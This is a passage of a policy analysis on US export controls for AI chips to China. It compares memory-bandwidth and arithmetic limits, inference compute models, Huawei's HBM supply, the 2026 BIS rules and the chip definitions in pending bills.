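The conclusion depends on all four. For instance, if Huawei could supply equally fast memory, a US limit on bandwidth would reduce Nvidia's sales without holding anyone back.

Somala names three developments that make inference more important. Reasoning models write more tokens per answer, and developers can train the next model on the best of those answers. Agents run for long periods and call the model again after every step. AI systems that do research need inference to plan their work and training hardware to run their experiments, so a developer with more inference capacity can explore more ideas at once. Somala expects small early advantages to compound. IFP adds that developers use inference chips to generate synthetic training data and run reinforcement learning.

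MIRI, a US research institute that studies AI risk, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that an ordinary model would need ten times as much training computation to match a reasoning model of similar scale on three sets of science and mathematics questions.

### How AI companies divide their computing power

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes two uses of extra inference. A company can use it in deployment, where each answer to a customer takes more computation, or in training, where the model's output helps to train a better model. Ord argues that rapid growth in deployment inference would make open-weight models, which anyone can download, somewhat less important and reduce the need for power-hungry data centres. The effects of growth in training inference are more ambiguous. For export limits, deployment inference mostly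 affects how many people a country's AI companies can serve, while training inference affects how good their models become.

Company figures show that serving customers takes up less computing power than the argument might suggest. In the table, estimates of how OpenAI splits its computing power come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and Anthropic's figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Estimates of the cost of final training runs, which produce a released model, come from Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese AI companies.

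| Company | Period | Serving customers, share of all computing | Final training runs, share of R&D computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | Less than half | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | – |
| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | At most 44% | – |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At most 27% | – |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | – | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | – | 12.3% |

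In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of this, and serving free users for up to another 7 percent. The remaining 66 percent or more went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its model Claude. Anthropic's own use of Claude is also inference, and it may grow, since Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core plan as using AI to improve AI.

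Final training runs are also a small part of R&D spending. According to Denain and Wu, the rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending, because chips that run experiments stand idle more often than chips in a final run.

The most important missing figure is how much computing power goes to reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of SemiAnalysis, report that the leading laboratories are focused on expanding it and that doing so has produced major gains in capability. Digital Applied, a consultancy, says in its blog post *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more computing power on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base model. The post generalises this to the frontier laboratories,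 but one company's product is weak evidence for that.

If Anthropic spent a third of its R&D computing on reinforcement learning, and the chips spent two thirds of that time generating attempts, generation would take roughly 15 percent of the company's computing power. Adding the computing that serves paying and free users would bring the share spent running models to as much as about half, before counting Anthropic's own use of Claude. The real share could easily be 15 points higher or lower, and some of it is prefill, which depends mainly on arithmetic speed. Inference therefore matters far more than it did when BIS first set its limits, but it hasn't replaced training.

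### Epoch AI's model of serving Kimi K2.6

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models in detail when memory limits inference. It covers Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 GB200s. The rack can do 720 quadrillion FP4 operations per second and read 576 TB per second from memory. The model's weights take up 500 GB in FP4.

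A typical request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. For each phase, Epoch AI calculates how long the arithmetic and the memory traffic would each take, and treats the longer time as the limit, as in the roofline model. The times below are for one batch of users.

| Phase | Arithmetic | Memory traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 8,000 tokens | 1 ms per user | 0.9 ms, plus 0.0005 ms per user |
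| Decode of 1,000 tokens | 0.3 to 0.5 ms per user | 868 ms, plus 0.5 ms per user |

The rack needs 868 milliseconds to read all the weights 1,000 times, once for each output token. Reading the KV cache takes 0.5 milliseconds per user. Epoch AI gives 0.3 milliseconds for the decode arithmetic in one place but uses 0.5 in its final sum.

Taken separately, the two phases behave as expected. Arithmetic limits prefill at any batch size, and memory limits decode. But operators can overlap them. While decode keeps the memory busy, the otherwise idle arithmetic units can work on the prefill of the next requests, a technique known as chunked prefill. For *B* users, the time for a whole batch is then the larger of two sums:

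1.5*B* milliseconds of arithmetic, or 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds of memory traffic

Memory traffic and arithmetic take equal time at about 869 users. With 100 users, memory traffic takes about 920 milliseconds and arithmetic only 150, so bandwidth limits the speed. Above 869 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding more users only slows each one down. Using the lower figure for decode arithmetic would move the crossover to about 1,090 users.

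Longer inputs lower this number. At 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI puts it at 130 users, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input length. Yet the same article calls long requests "more deeply memory-bound". The two statements are compatible only if they assume different amounts of new input. Epoch AI's formula treats each request as a single turn, so the rack must process the entire input from the beginning. But a coding agent mostly resends text the chip has already processed. In SemiAnalysis's recorded agent sessions, the KV cache could supply more than 95 percent of the input.

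The formulas show that such an agent needs memory bandwidth rather than the arithmetic speed needed to read a long document for the first time. Suppose that 128,000 tokens are already in the cache and each user adds 1,000 new ones before the model writes 1,000 tokens of output. The arithmetic takes roughly 4 to 7 milliseconds per user, depending on which of Epoch AI's two figures one scales up. Memory traffic takes about 7.5 milliseconds per user on top of the fixed 868 milliseconds, so memory is the limit for any number of users.

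Epoch AI also compared its model with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. The model fit best when chips were assumed to reach 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Applying the two percentages to the formula for 8,000-token requests raises the switching point from 869 users to about 4,500. Because the model leaves out the time chips spend exchanging data, the 30 percent figure includes that time, and some of the apparent memory shortage is really an interconnect shortage.

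Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) measured nearly the same figure directly in *RPU*. They ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for 32 users on four H100s, and decode used 32 percent of the peak memory bandwidth. The chips drew 90 percent of their rated power during prefill and 34 percent during decode. The arithmetic units were mostly idle during decode, as Somala's argument requires, but about two thirds of the memory bandwidth was also unused.

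### Methods that cut memory traffic

Model designers and operators have several ways to get more tokens from the same bandwidth. Some also shift the bottleneck from memory towards arithmetic, which makes a chip's TPP more important, while others speed up decode but leave memory as the bottleneck.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced and Kimi K2.6 also uses, compresses the KV cache by storing one short list of numbers per token in each layer instead of full keys and values. Kimi's cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token in FP8, compared with 164 for Llama 3.1 70B. Somala puts the saving at over 90 percent. The method requires extra arithmetic because, during decode, the chip compares tokens using the compressed lists, which are longer than the key each attention head would otherwise use. Epoch AI estimates that attention therefore takes three to four times as much arithmetic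 per token as in an uncompressed model of the same shape. Somala accepts that the method brings short and medium texts closer to being limited by arithmetic, and so widens the gap between leading chips and older ones.

Speculative decoding generates several tokens each time the weights are read from memory. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass, keeping those that match what it would have generated. Epoch AI estimates the gain at about threefold for decode at a fixed batch size and 1.6 to 2-fold for the whole request, since prefill gets no benefit. If checking the draft tokens adds little arithmetic, a threefold cut in memory traffic would lower the switching point for 8,000-token requests from 869 users to about 220.

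Storing the weights in fewer bits has a similar effect on chips without fast low-precision units. Ignoring the cache, an H20 running a 70-billion-parameter model in FP8 needs 37 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy. With 4-bit weights, it reads half as many bytes but does no less arithmetic, so it needs at most 18 or 19.

With sparse attention, the chip reads only a small selection of earlier tokens from the cache for each new token. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, Tschand, Oswald and colleagues (2026) analysed three recent models that reduce attention in different ways. GLM-5.2 selects 2,048 earlier tokens. Gemma 4 restricts 50 of its 60 layers to the most recent 1,024 tokens. Nemotron 3 Ultra replaces attention in most of its 108 layers with a running summary of fixed size.

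In ordinary attention, a chip serving *B* users with texts of *C* tokens performs 4*BCd* operations and reads at least 2*BCvp* bytes, where *d* is the model's width, *v* the width of the stored cache and *p* the bytes per number. Dividing one by the other gives

2*d* / (*vp*)

operations per byte. The text length cancels out. If the chip attends to 2,048 tokens instead of 128,000, it does about 60 times less arithmetic and reads about 60 times fewer bytes, so the intensity stays the same. Attention gets much faster, but memory still limits it. The choice of tokens also takes work, since GLM-5.2 has to scan a compressed index of the whole text to find the 2,048 that matter.

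Nvidia's Rubin has a balance point of 758 operations per byte, and Tschand and colleagues found every stage of decode well below it in all the cases they modelled. Intensity rises with the number of users only in the layers outside attention. These figures are calculated bounds, not measurements. Most of the team works at Nvidia, which now sells SRAM chips for decode, but the algebra doesn't depend on who did it. Their result doesn't contradict Epoch AI's, because they examined decode alone, and Epoch AI's switch to an arithmetic limit comes largely from prefill that shares the same chips.

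Memory capacity remains a problem with sparse attention. The tokens it will need aren't known in advance, so the full cache normally has to stay in HBM, according to LMSYS's *HiSparse* (2026), a post by a group that develops serving software. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026), about another serving program, explains why this is a problem with agents. When the cache fills up, the operator can drop a user's cache and process the text again later, or move it to the server's main memory, where ordinary attention can't use it. HiSparse keeps much of the cache outside the GPU, which works because sparse attention needs only a few entries at a time. A chip with little HBM could then serve more agents than its capacity suggests.

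All these methods weaken the claim that bandwidth is *the* limit on inference, especially for short requests in large batches. They don't overturn it for agents, whose long histories require heavy memory traffic even when the cache is compressed.

### What a chip with little arithmetic can do for training

A chip can combine high bandwidth with a low TPP, as the H20 does, and designers could go much further. Adiletta and colleagues propose a chip that gives 70 to 80 percent of its power to the memory interfaces, compared with 30 to 40 percent on current accelerators. Its memory stacks would hold only 768 megabytes each but keep a bandwidth of 256 GB per second, because much of the silicon in a normal stack adds capacity, not speed. In simulation, the design answered a single user of Llama 3 405B up to 45 times as fast as H100s with the same rated power. Nobody has built it, but it shows that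 a TPP limit does not by itself cap decode speed.

Somala, by contrast, understates the gap between GPU generations. He estimates that a GPU one generation old might deliver 60 to 70 percent of the current generation's inference performance, but in SemiAnalysis's later agent benchmark, B300s produced 12 times as much output per dollar as H100s.

Chips like the H20 also help to build better models, at least for reinforcement learning. An H20 would generate attempts about 19 percent faster than an H100, because memory bandwidth limits that step, but would take 6.7 times as long to update the parameters. If an H100 spent 80 percent of its time generating and 20 percent updating, an H20 working alone would take about twice as long to do the whole job, although it has only 15 percent of the TPP. H20s are more useful alongside H100s. One H100 for the updates and three or four H20s for the generation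 could replace five H100s doing both. This estimate leaves out the time needed to send new parameters between the groups, and the advantage shrinks if generation takes up a smaller share of the time.

In pre-training, large numbers can make up for the H20's slow arithmetic. The Chinese order for about 1.3 million H20s in 2025 had the combined TPP of about 194,000 H100s, some 95 times that of the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. Building a single cluster of that size would be impractical, but a small part of the order would be enough to repeat DeepSeek's run. IFP also cites indirect evidence, from Tencent's reports, that the company may have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. IFP calculates that this would have taken at least four months on a cluster below the US supercomputer threshold, and infers that Tencent probably built a larger one.

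### Could China get the bandwidth elsewhere?

Huawei is the main alternative supplier to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Measured by arithmetic speed, Huawei's output equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. HBM supply is Huawei's main constraint, and the memory for its 2026 chips comes from four sources.

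| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory | Bandwidth per chip (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 1,600 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 4,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 4,000 |

Huawei's 950PR and 950DT use the same processor die. It sells the version with slow memory for prefill and saves its scarce HBM for the decode version, which suggests that its engineers regard bandwidth as the scarcer resource.

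Huawei's 2026 output in the table has the memory bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s. By the same measure, the 1.3 million H20s in the 2025 order equal about 1.55 million H100s. An order of that size would add 135 percent to Huawei's 2026 output in bandwidth but only 22 percent in arithmetic speed. A regulator who looked only at TPP would therefore have seen a modest addition to China's supply.

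Epoch AI also expects Chinese firms' stockpile of foreign HBM, bought before December 2024, to run out by the end of 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output measured by arithmetic speed would stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Measured by bandwidth, it would rise from 1.4 percent in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. Smuggling could add to this, but Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it rests on unexplained revenue at two Samsung distributors. Even if Huawei got ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

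HBM is scarce worldwide, so an exported chip uses memory that another buyer wanted. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that HBM and advanced packaging, not processor dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. IFP similarly argued that every production slot Nvidia gave to Chinese H20 orders could have gone to chips for American and allied buyers.

Somala argues that China needs less hardware than these numbers imply because its software is more efficient. Running DeepSeek's R1 cost about 27 times less than running OpenAI's o1, so a 30-fold advantage in efficiency would outweigh a 15-fold disadvantage in chips. This is the weakest step in his case, because the prices companies charge include profit margins, which can be large. Anthropic kept about 85 percent of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies can use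 them too. Somala also argues that China has many idle GPUs in small, scattered clusters that suit inference. That held better for the models of 2023 than for large mixture-of-experts models, which run best on many well-connected chips.

The premise about supply is therefore strong for now but likely to weaken. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's usable HBM supply to fall from 73 times Huawei's supply from Chinese makers in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic speed per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7-fold to about 9-fold, because American controls on chipmaking equipment keep Huawei on older manufacturing processes. By 2028, Chinese HBM alone could give Huawei's chips the bandwidth of 2.8 million H100s a year, and 1.3 million H20s would add about half that amount instead of five times as much. Arithmetic speed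 would then be harder for China to produce than memory bandwidth, so a limit on TPP would restrict more of what China lacks.

### Leicht's case for exporting inference chips

A government could accept all four premises and still decide against a bandwidth limit. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht sets out the best argument for that decision but does not endorse it.

In Leicht's account, Washington told Beijing from 2022 on that it wanted to stop China from building frontier models, not to slow its economy. China adjusted, and its AI plans depend on using models in every industry, which takes a great deal of inference but few training chips. A ban on inference chips would directly hinder those plans, and Chinese leaders could reasonably ask what Washington would restrict next.

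Leicht then asks who would gain from a change. Someone who thinks the United States is ahead and the race has stayed commercial and fairly peaceful should want to avoid shocks. China is already doing most of what it can to compete economically, so it might respond in other ways, such as sabotage, tighter controls on rare materials, or an earlier move against Taiwan. Leicht doesn't predict any of these, but thinks China is unlikely to do nothing.

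Exports would also delay a Chinese rival to Nvidia's software. Chinese companies will prefer Nvidia chips as long as they can buy them, so Huawei's software will have fewer demanding users. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects export controls to push more work onto Ascend, where each problem customers run into helps Huawei improve its software.

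Leicht raises a serious objection on the same commercial grounds, that every H20 serving a Chinese customer frees a Huawei chip to compete with American products abroad. A second reply is that the United States could rent out H20s in foreign data centres instead of selling them. Leicht likes the idea but doubts that China would build its economy on computers that Washington can switch off. The November 2026 limit on remote access wouldn't prevent such rentals, because it doesn't cover the H20.

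The case depends most on the line between running models and developing them. Leicht admits that the line has blurred but maintains that a country with nothing but H20s could not build a competitive frontier model. That may be true, but Chinese laboratories also have H800s, smuggled chips and Ascends. In reinforcement learning, a few H20s can replace several H100s if the laboratory has one H100 for the updates. Exporting inference chips therefore helps frontier development, though less than exporting training chips would.

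US policy has since moved away from the doctrine that Leicht wanted to preserve, but not towards tighter limits on inference. Under the January 2026 ceilings, BIS will consider exports of the H200, which has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. A government trying to block frontier training while allowing deployment would instead have set a low ceiling on TPP and a high one on bandwidth. Leicht's argument is a good reason to leave bandwidth unrestricted only if TPP is strictly limited.

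### Does training still set the frontier?

The other main reply to Somala and IFP is that inference only draws out abilities that training has put into a model. Epoch AI's response to Ord argues that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do tasks that it could not do before with any amount of computing at run time. It also argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so a country short of inference capacity today can run a model of the same quality much more cheaply a few years later. On this view, a bandwidth limit delays the spread of AI use in China, while a TPP limit affects what China's best models can do.

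Spending patterns partly fit this view. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold, while its spending on serving customers grew 2.3-fold. The company said that demand exceeded its capacity, so it could have used more of its new chips to serve customers, but it chose to put most of them into R&D.

But the kind of training has changed. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, also by Ord, describes 2018 to 2023 as an era when developers scaled up pre-training, a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Since then they have made little progress that way and have turned to reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning needs as much computing power as the title implies, and chips spend most of it generating text, then progress in training also depends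 on bandwidth. Denain and Wu make a similar assumption in their cost estimates. They expect chips to reach 15 to 35 percent of peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, because so much of it is inference.

MIRI's tenfold gain from reasoning doesn't settle whether memory bandwidth is decisive, because American laboratories use reasoning too. The gain is larger than the 6.7-fold difference in arithmetic speed between an H100 and an H20, but since both sides benefit, it doesn't by itself let a laboratory with weak chips catch up by having its models think for longer. The relevant resource for an export limit is the one that Chinese developers would be short of relative to their rivals.

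Whether a limit on bandwidth slows a laboratory's frontier work depends on the mix of chips it already owns. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and any laboratory with several kinds of chip can divide its work similarly. A company that receives H20s can use them to serve customers and generate attempts, and move its H100s and H800s to pre-training and updates. The extra bandwidth frees arithmetic-rich chips for training, until none are left to move. A limit on bandwidth therefore slows frontier work at a laboratory that still uses such chips for inference. Once a laboratory has moved them all to training, extra bandwidth mainly lets it serve more customers and generate more text, and TPP determines how large a model it can pre-train.

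## Combining several attributes into one rule

When a rule limits several specifications, how the limits combine matters as much as where each one is set. A regulator can require a licence only for chips that reach every limit, or for chips that reach at least one.

### "And" rules and "or" rules

Suppose a regulator sets limits of 4,800 TPP and 3,000 GB per second of memory bandwidth. If a chip needs a licence only when it reaches both limits, Nvidia could sell the H100 without one by cutting its memory bandwidth by about a tenth. If a chip needs a licence when it reaches either limit, Nvidia would also have to cut the H100's TPP by 70 percent. But this second rule would cover more chips, including the H20, which has slow arithmetic and fast memory, and any chip that has memory this fast for reasons unrelated to AI.

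The October 2022 rule covered only chips that met thresholds for both TPP and interconnect bandwidth, so Nvidia could keep selling in China by slowing the links of the A800 and H800. The October 2023 rule covers a chip that meets any one of several tests, including one based on TPP alone. Some of these tests still combine conditions, requiring a minimum performance density so that older chips are left out. A rule can therefore block redesigns by including several alternative tests, and leave out chips that don't matter by requiring more than one condition within a test.

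A regulator can also add specifications together. The April 2025 letters reportedly limited memory bandwidth and input-output bandwidth separately and also capped their sum at 1,700 GB per second. With only the separate limits, a chip could have reached almost 2,500 GB per second in total. The disadvantage of a sum is that it counts a byte from memory the same as a byte from another chip, although their relative value depends on the workload.

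### The ceilings of January 2026

BIS's January 2026 policy offers case-by-case review for chips bound for China if their TPP is below 21,000 and their total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. A chip that reaches either limit still faces a presumption of denial, so the restriction works as an "or" rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security appears to have chosen the limits to fit particular products. It describes the eligible chips as the H200 "and its equivalents, as well as less advanced chips", and gives AMD's MI325X, a data-centre GPU, as its other example. By AMD's published specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second, which put it less than 1 percent under the TPP ceiling and about 8 percent under the memory bandwidth ceiling. The H200 is well below both.

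The agency justifies the policy in general terms, as a way to maintain American technological superiority and leadership in AI. The policy's conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply, and to keep exports from using up factory capacity that American buyers need. The agency doesn't explain why the ceilings are 21,000 and 6,500, or what a buyer could train or run with chips at those levels. It also issued the rule without first asking for public comments, as export-control law allows, so nobody had a formal chance to raise these questions beforehand.

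The memory ceiling did not change how the rule treated any of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs on sale at the time, because the B200 and B300 exceed both ceilings and the H200 exceeds neither. The memory ceiling would matter if a maker fitted an H200 with faster memory, but the rule's cutoff date probably excludes new chips.

The ceilings also affect only chips that already need a licence, which entry 3A090 decides by TPP and performance density. If Nvidia fitted the H20 with newer HBM that delivered 7,000 GB per second, the chip would remain outside 3A090 and the memory ceiling would not apply to it. Only a letter like the one of April 2025 could require a licence for it. The published memory limit therefore restricts chips with strong arithmetic but misses chips designed mainly for decode, which benefit most from fast memory.

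The rule also caps quantities. The total TPP of a product shipped to China can't exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers. Since both totals refer to the same chip, the maker can ship up to one chip to China for every two it has shipped to US customers. The count starts when the product first went on sale, so the allowance never shrinks, even after American buyers move on to newer chips. A maker with two eligible products gets a separate allowance for each.

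### Limits on totals

A limit on each chip doesn't restrict how many chips a buyer can combine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this for rented computing in a November 2026 rule, which applies when an exporter knows that a foreign data centre will give Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) bases this limit on the computing power needed to train or run advanced models, which could help a government develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage. Data centres that supply computing only for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat.

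Because the limit counts only TPP, the amount of everything else it allows depends on the chip. The table shows roughly how many chips of each type add up to 12 million TPP and what they provide together. A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes, and a terabyte (TB) is a thousand.

| Chip | Number of chips | Peak FP8 speed (quadrillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (PB per second) | Memory capacity (TB) |
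|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 1,500 | 2.5 | 61 |
| H200 | 758 | 1,500 | 3.6 | 107 |
| B300 | 222 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 64 |
| Groq 3 | 1,250 | 1,500 | 188, from SRAM | 0.6 |

A Chinese company renting H200s can have twice the memory bandwidth and one and a half times the FP8 speed of a company renting B300s. The B300s make up for this only in FP4. Epoch AI's index for agent workloads favours the latest Blackwell chips, in racks of 72, by about two to one, even though the bandwidth and FP8 figures might lead a regulator who wanted to restrict inference to conclude that the limit favours H200s far too much. Adding up memory bandwidth would therefore not rank the two clusters correctly either.

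BIS could add a second cap, on total memory bandwidth. If BIS set it at the 2.5 PB per second that 758 H100s provide, a company could rent only about 530 H200s, and the limit on B300s would stay at 222. The cap would still not cover the H20, because the November rule counts only chips that fall under 3A090 or the related entry for computers. A data centre could rent Chinese customers 5,000 H20s, which together have almost 12 million TPP and 20 PB per second of memory bandwidth, without needing a licence under this rule.

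The limit restricts training a large model more than running one. DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the limit, so repeating that run on a cluster just under the limit would take at least 2.7 times as long. In Epoch AI's model of inference, one rack of 72 GB200s can run a trillion-parameter model. Four such racks have a combined TPP of about 11.5 million, just under the limit. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to run a model of that size for thousands of users, though not enough to serve a mass market from one site.

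How much the rule restricts in practice depends on what counts towards the 12 million threshold. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as one system. Two unrelated operators could therefore apparently each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company without exceeding it. It is also unclear whether an operator with ten small Chinese customers must count their use together, since National Law Review (2026) describes the limit in terms of access by "a company" and Morrison Foerster in terms of "companies". Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on both the threshold and the counting method by 19 January 2027.

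ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access provides about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and about a third of what is usable for training the most advanced models. It estimates that these rented clusters equal about 1.2 million H100s, nearly 1,600 times the limit for a data centre. If BIS enforces the rule strictly, the exact threshold hardly matters, since most of these clusters would be far above it. But BIS could still grant licences, because it will consider applications case by case, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the agency hasn't explained which factors it will weigh. ChinaTalk adds that the rule leaves out data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

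### The chip definitions before Congress

Two bills would put a memory limit into law. The GAIN AI Act would require chip makers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and some other countries. The bill would cover the H20 through measures such as memory bandwidth, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require BIS to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence.

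Both bills use the same numbers, which appear in the GAIN text published by the Senate Banking Committee and in U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). A chip is covered if it meets any one of these tests:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more
- a total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB per second or more, an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 or more, or a sum of the two of 1,700 or more

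The three arithmetic tests together cover the same chips as the two categories of the 2023 rule. The bandwidth test uses the same numbers that Intel reportedly gave its customers after the government's April 2025 letters. The bills would combine a published rule with limits that had reached the public only through leaks, and a chip that met any one of the tests would be covered. Nvidia could therefore no longer avoid the limits by reducing a chip's arithmetic performance and improving its memory.

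An "or" rule can cover chips that nobody meant to restrict. The Senate version of AI OVERWATCH deals with this by excluding central processing units and chips that their makers did not design or market for data centres. Without the second exclusion, the bandwidth test would cover a gaming card like the RTX 5090. The bill may still cover the chips in data-centre network switches, which can exchange thousands of gigabytes per second and are marketed for data centres. That could depend on whether such a chip has a "digital processing unit", a term the definition uses.

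The Senate bill also has a stricter category of "restricted" chips, for which BIS would have to refuse every licence to China. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 21. The H200 narrowly avoids the ban because its density is about 19.5. Chips that first go on sale after 1 January 2026 face much lower limits, the same ones as in the three arithmetic tests above. The table compares how the rules and the Senate bill treat some real chips.

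| Chip | October 2022 entry | October 2023 entry | Below both January 2026 ceilings | Senate AI OVERWATCH bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, but needs no licence | Not covered |
| L4 | Not covered | Covered | Yes | Licence possible |
| H20 | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, but 3A090 requires no licence | Licence possible |
| H800 | Not covered | Covered | Yes | Licence possible |
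| H200 | Covered | Covered | Yes | Licence possible |
| B300 | Covered | Covered | No | Ban |
| Groq 3 | Covered | Covered | Yes, but probably too new | Ban |

The bill would ban exports of Groq 3 because Nvidia announced it in March 2026 and its TPP is above 4,800, even though the definition of DRAM bandwidth does not count the chip's very fast SRAM.

The ban on restricted chips does not depend on memory. If Nvidia released a successor to the H20 in 2027 with the same processing performance and far more memory bandwidth, BIS could still license it, but a chip with the H20's memory and density and 1.4 percent more TPP would be banned outright. The bill would also cover products "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those in 3A090. Officials could use this phrase against chips designed just below a limit, such as the L2, but exporters would find it harder to tell in advance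 whether they need a licence.

A law is harder to correct than a BIS rule. Under S. 3150, the Senate's GAIN bill, BIS could not add new measures to the definition until 36 months after the bill became law. AI OVERWATCH's waiting period would start when the administration sent Congress a required strategy document, and would last 18 months in the House version and 24 months in the Senate version. Peak FP16 speed almost triples in 24 months and nearly quintuples in 36 at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the best chips of each year. The delay would matter most if a new kind of chip, such as a small one that runs models from SRAM, stayed under all four tests. BIS could still restrict it under its own rules, but could not bring it under the law's protections until the waiting period ended.

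Neither bill has moved quickly. S. 3150, introduced in November 2025, was still with the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 3150 (119th) Bill Overview*. An earlier version, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), also set a policy of refusing licences for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which the January 2026 ceilings contradict. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its AI OVERWATCH bill in early 2026, according to 3DTested's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, and the Senate version went to the Banking Committee on 30 April. In June, Representative Brian Mast proposed the same chip definition as an amendment, which the House Rules Committee published. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

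### Fixed, sliding and rolling thresholds

A fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the best American chips as those chips improve. Nvidia's Rubin chip already has more than nine times the TPP that the January 2026 ceiling allows. *Back to the Future*, a 2025 note by the China research firm Rhodium Group, calls this approach "freeze-in-place" and attributes it to the Biden administration, which wanted as wide a lead over China as possible. The alternative is a "sliding scale", in which Washington allows better chips as Chinese companies learn to make better ones. It relies on the old export-control argument that there is little point in refusing to sell what a buyer can get elsewhere.

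Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on competition with China, proposed a formula for this idea, a "rolling technical threshold", in an August 2025 letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). BIS would allow sales only of chips that are at most marginally better than the best chip China can make in commercially relevant quantities. It would compare chips on TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, using a yearly assessment by the intelligence agencies. Moolenaar argued that basing the limit on American technology, for instance by selling China a chip with half the performance of the best American one, would help China advance much faster.

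The letter also proposed capping China's total computing power, from both its own chips and imported ones, at 10 percent of the American total. Moolenaar wanted to prevent "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips", in which a buyer accumulates many chips that each comply with the limit.

In April 2026 he put the proposal into a draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. The draft sets the limit for each exported chip at no more than 110 percent of the best Chinese chip's performance. That Chinese chip must be in steady production, in numbers that could meet at least 25 percent of yearly demand in China and the other countries the bill covers. If no Chinese chip qualifies, BIS must refuse all exports. The draft also lowers the cap on total computing power to 5 percent and includes chips that Chinese companies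 rent abroad.

The result depends heavily on which Chinese chip qualifies. The table applies the 110 percent rule to the memory bandwidth of Huawei's 2026 chips.

| Chip that sets the limit | Its memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Limit at 110 percent | H20 (4,000) | H200 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1,600 | 1,760 | Above | Above |
| Ascend 910C | 3,200 | 3,520 | Above | Above |
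| Ascend 950DT | 4,000 | 4,400 | Below | Above |
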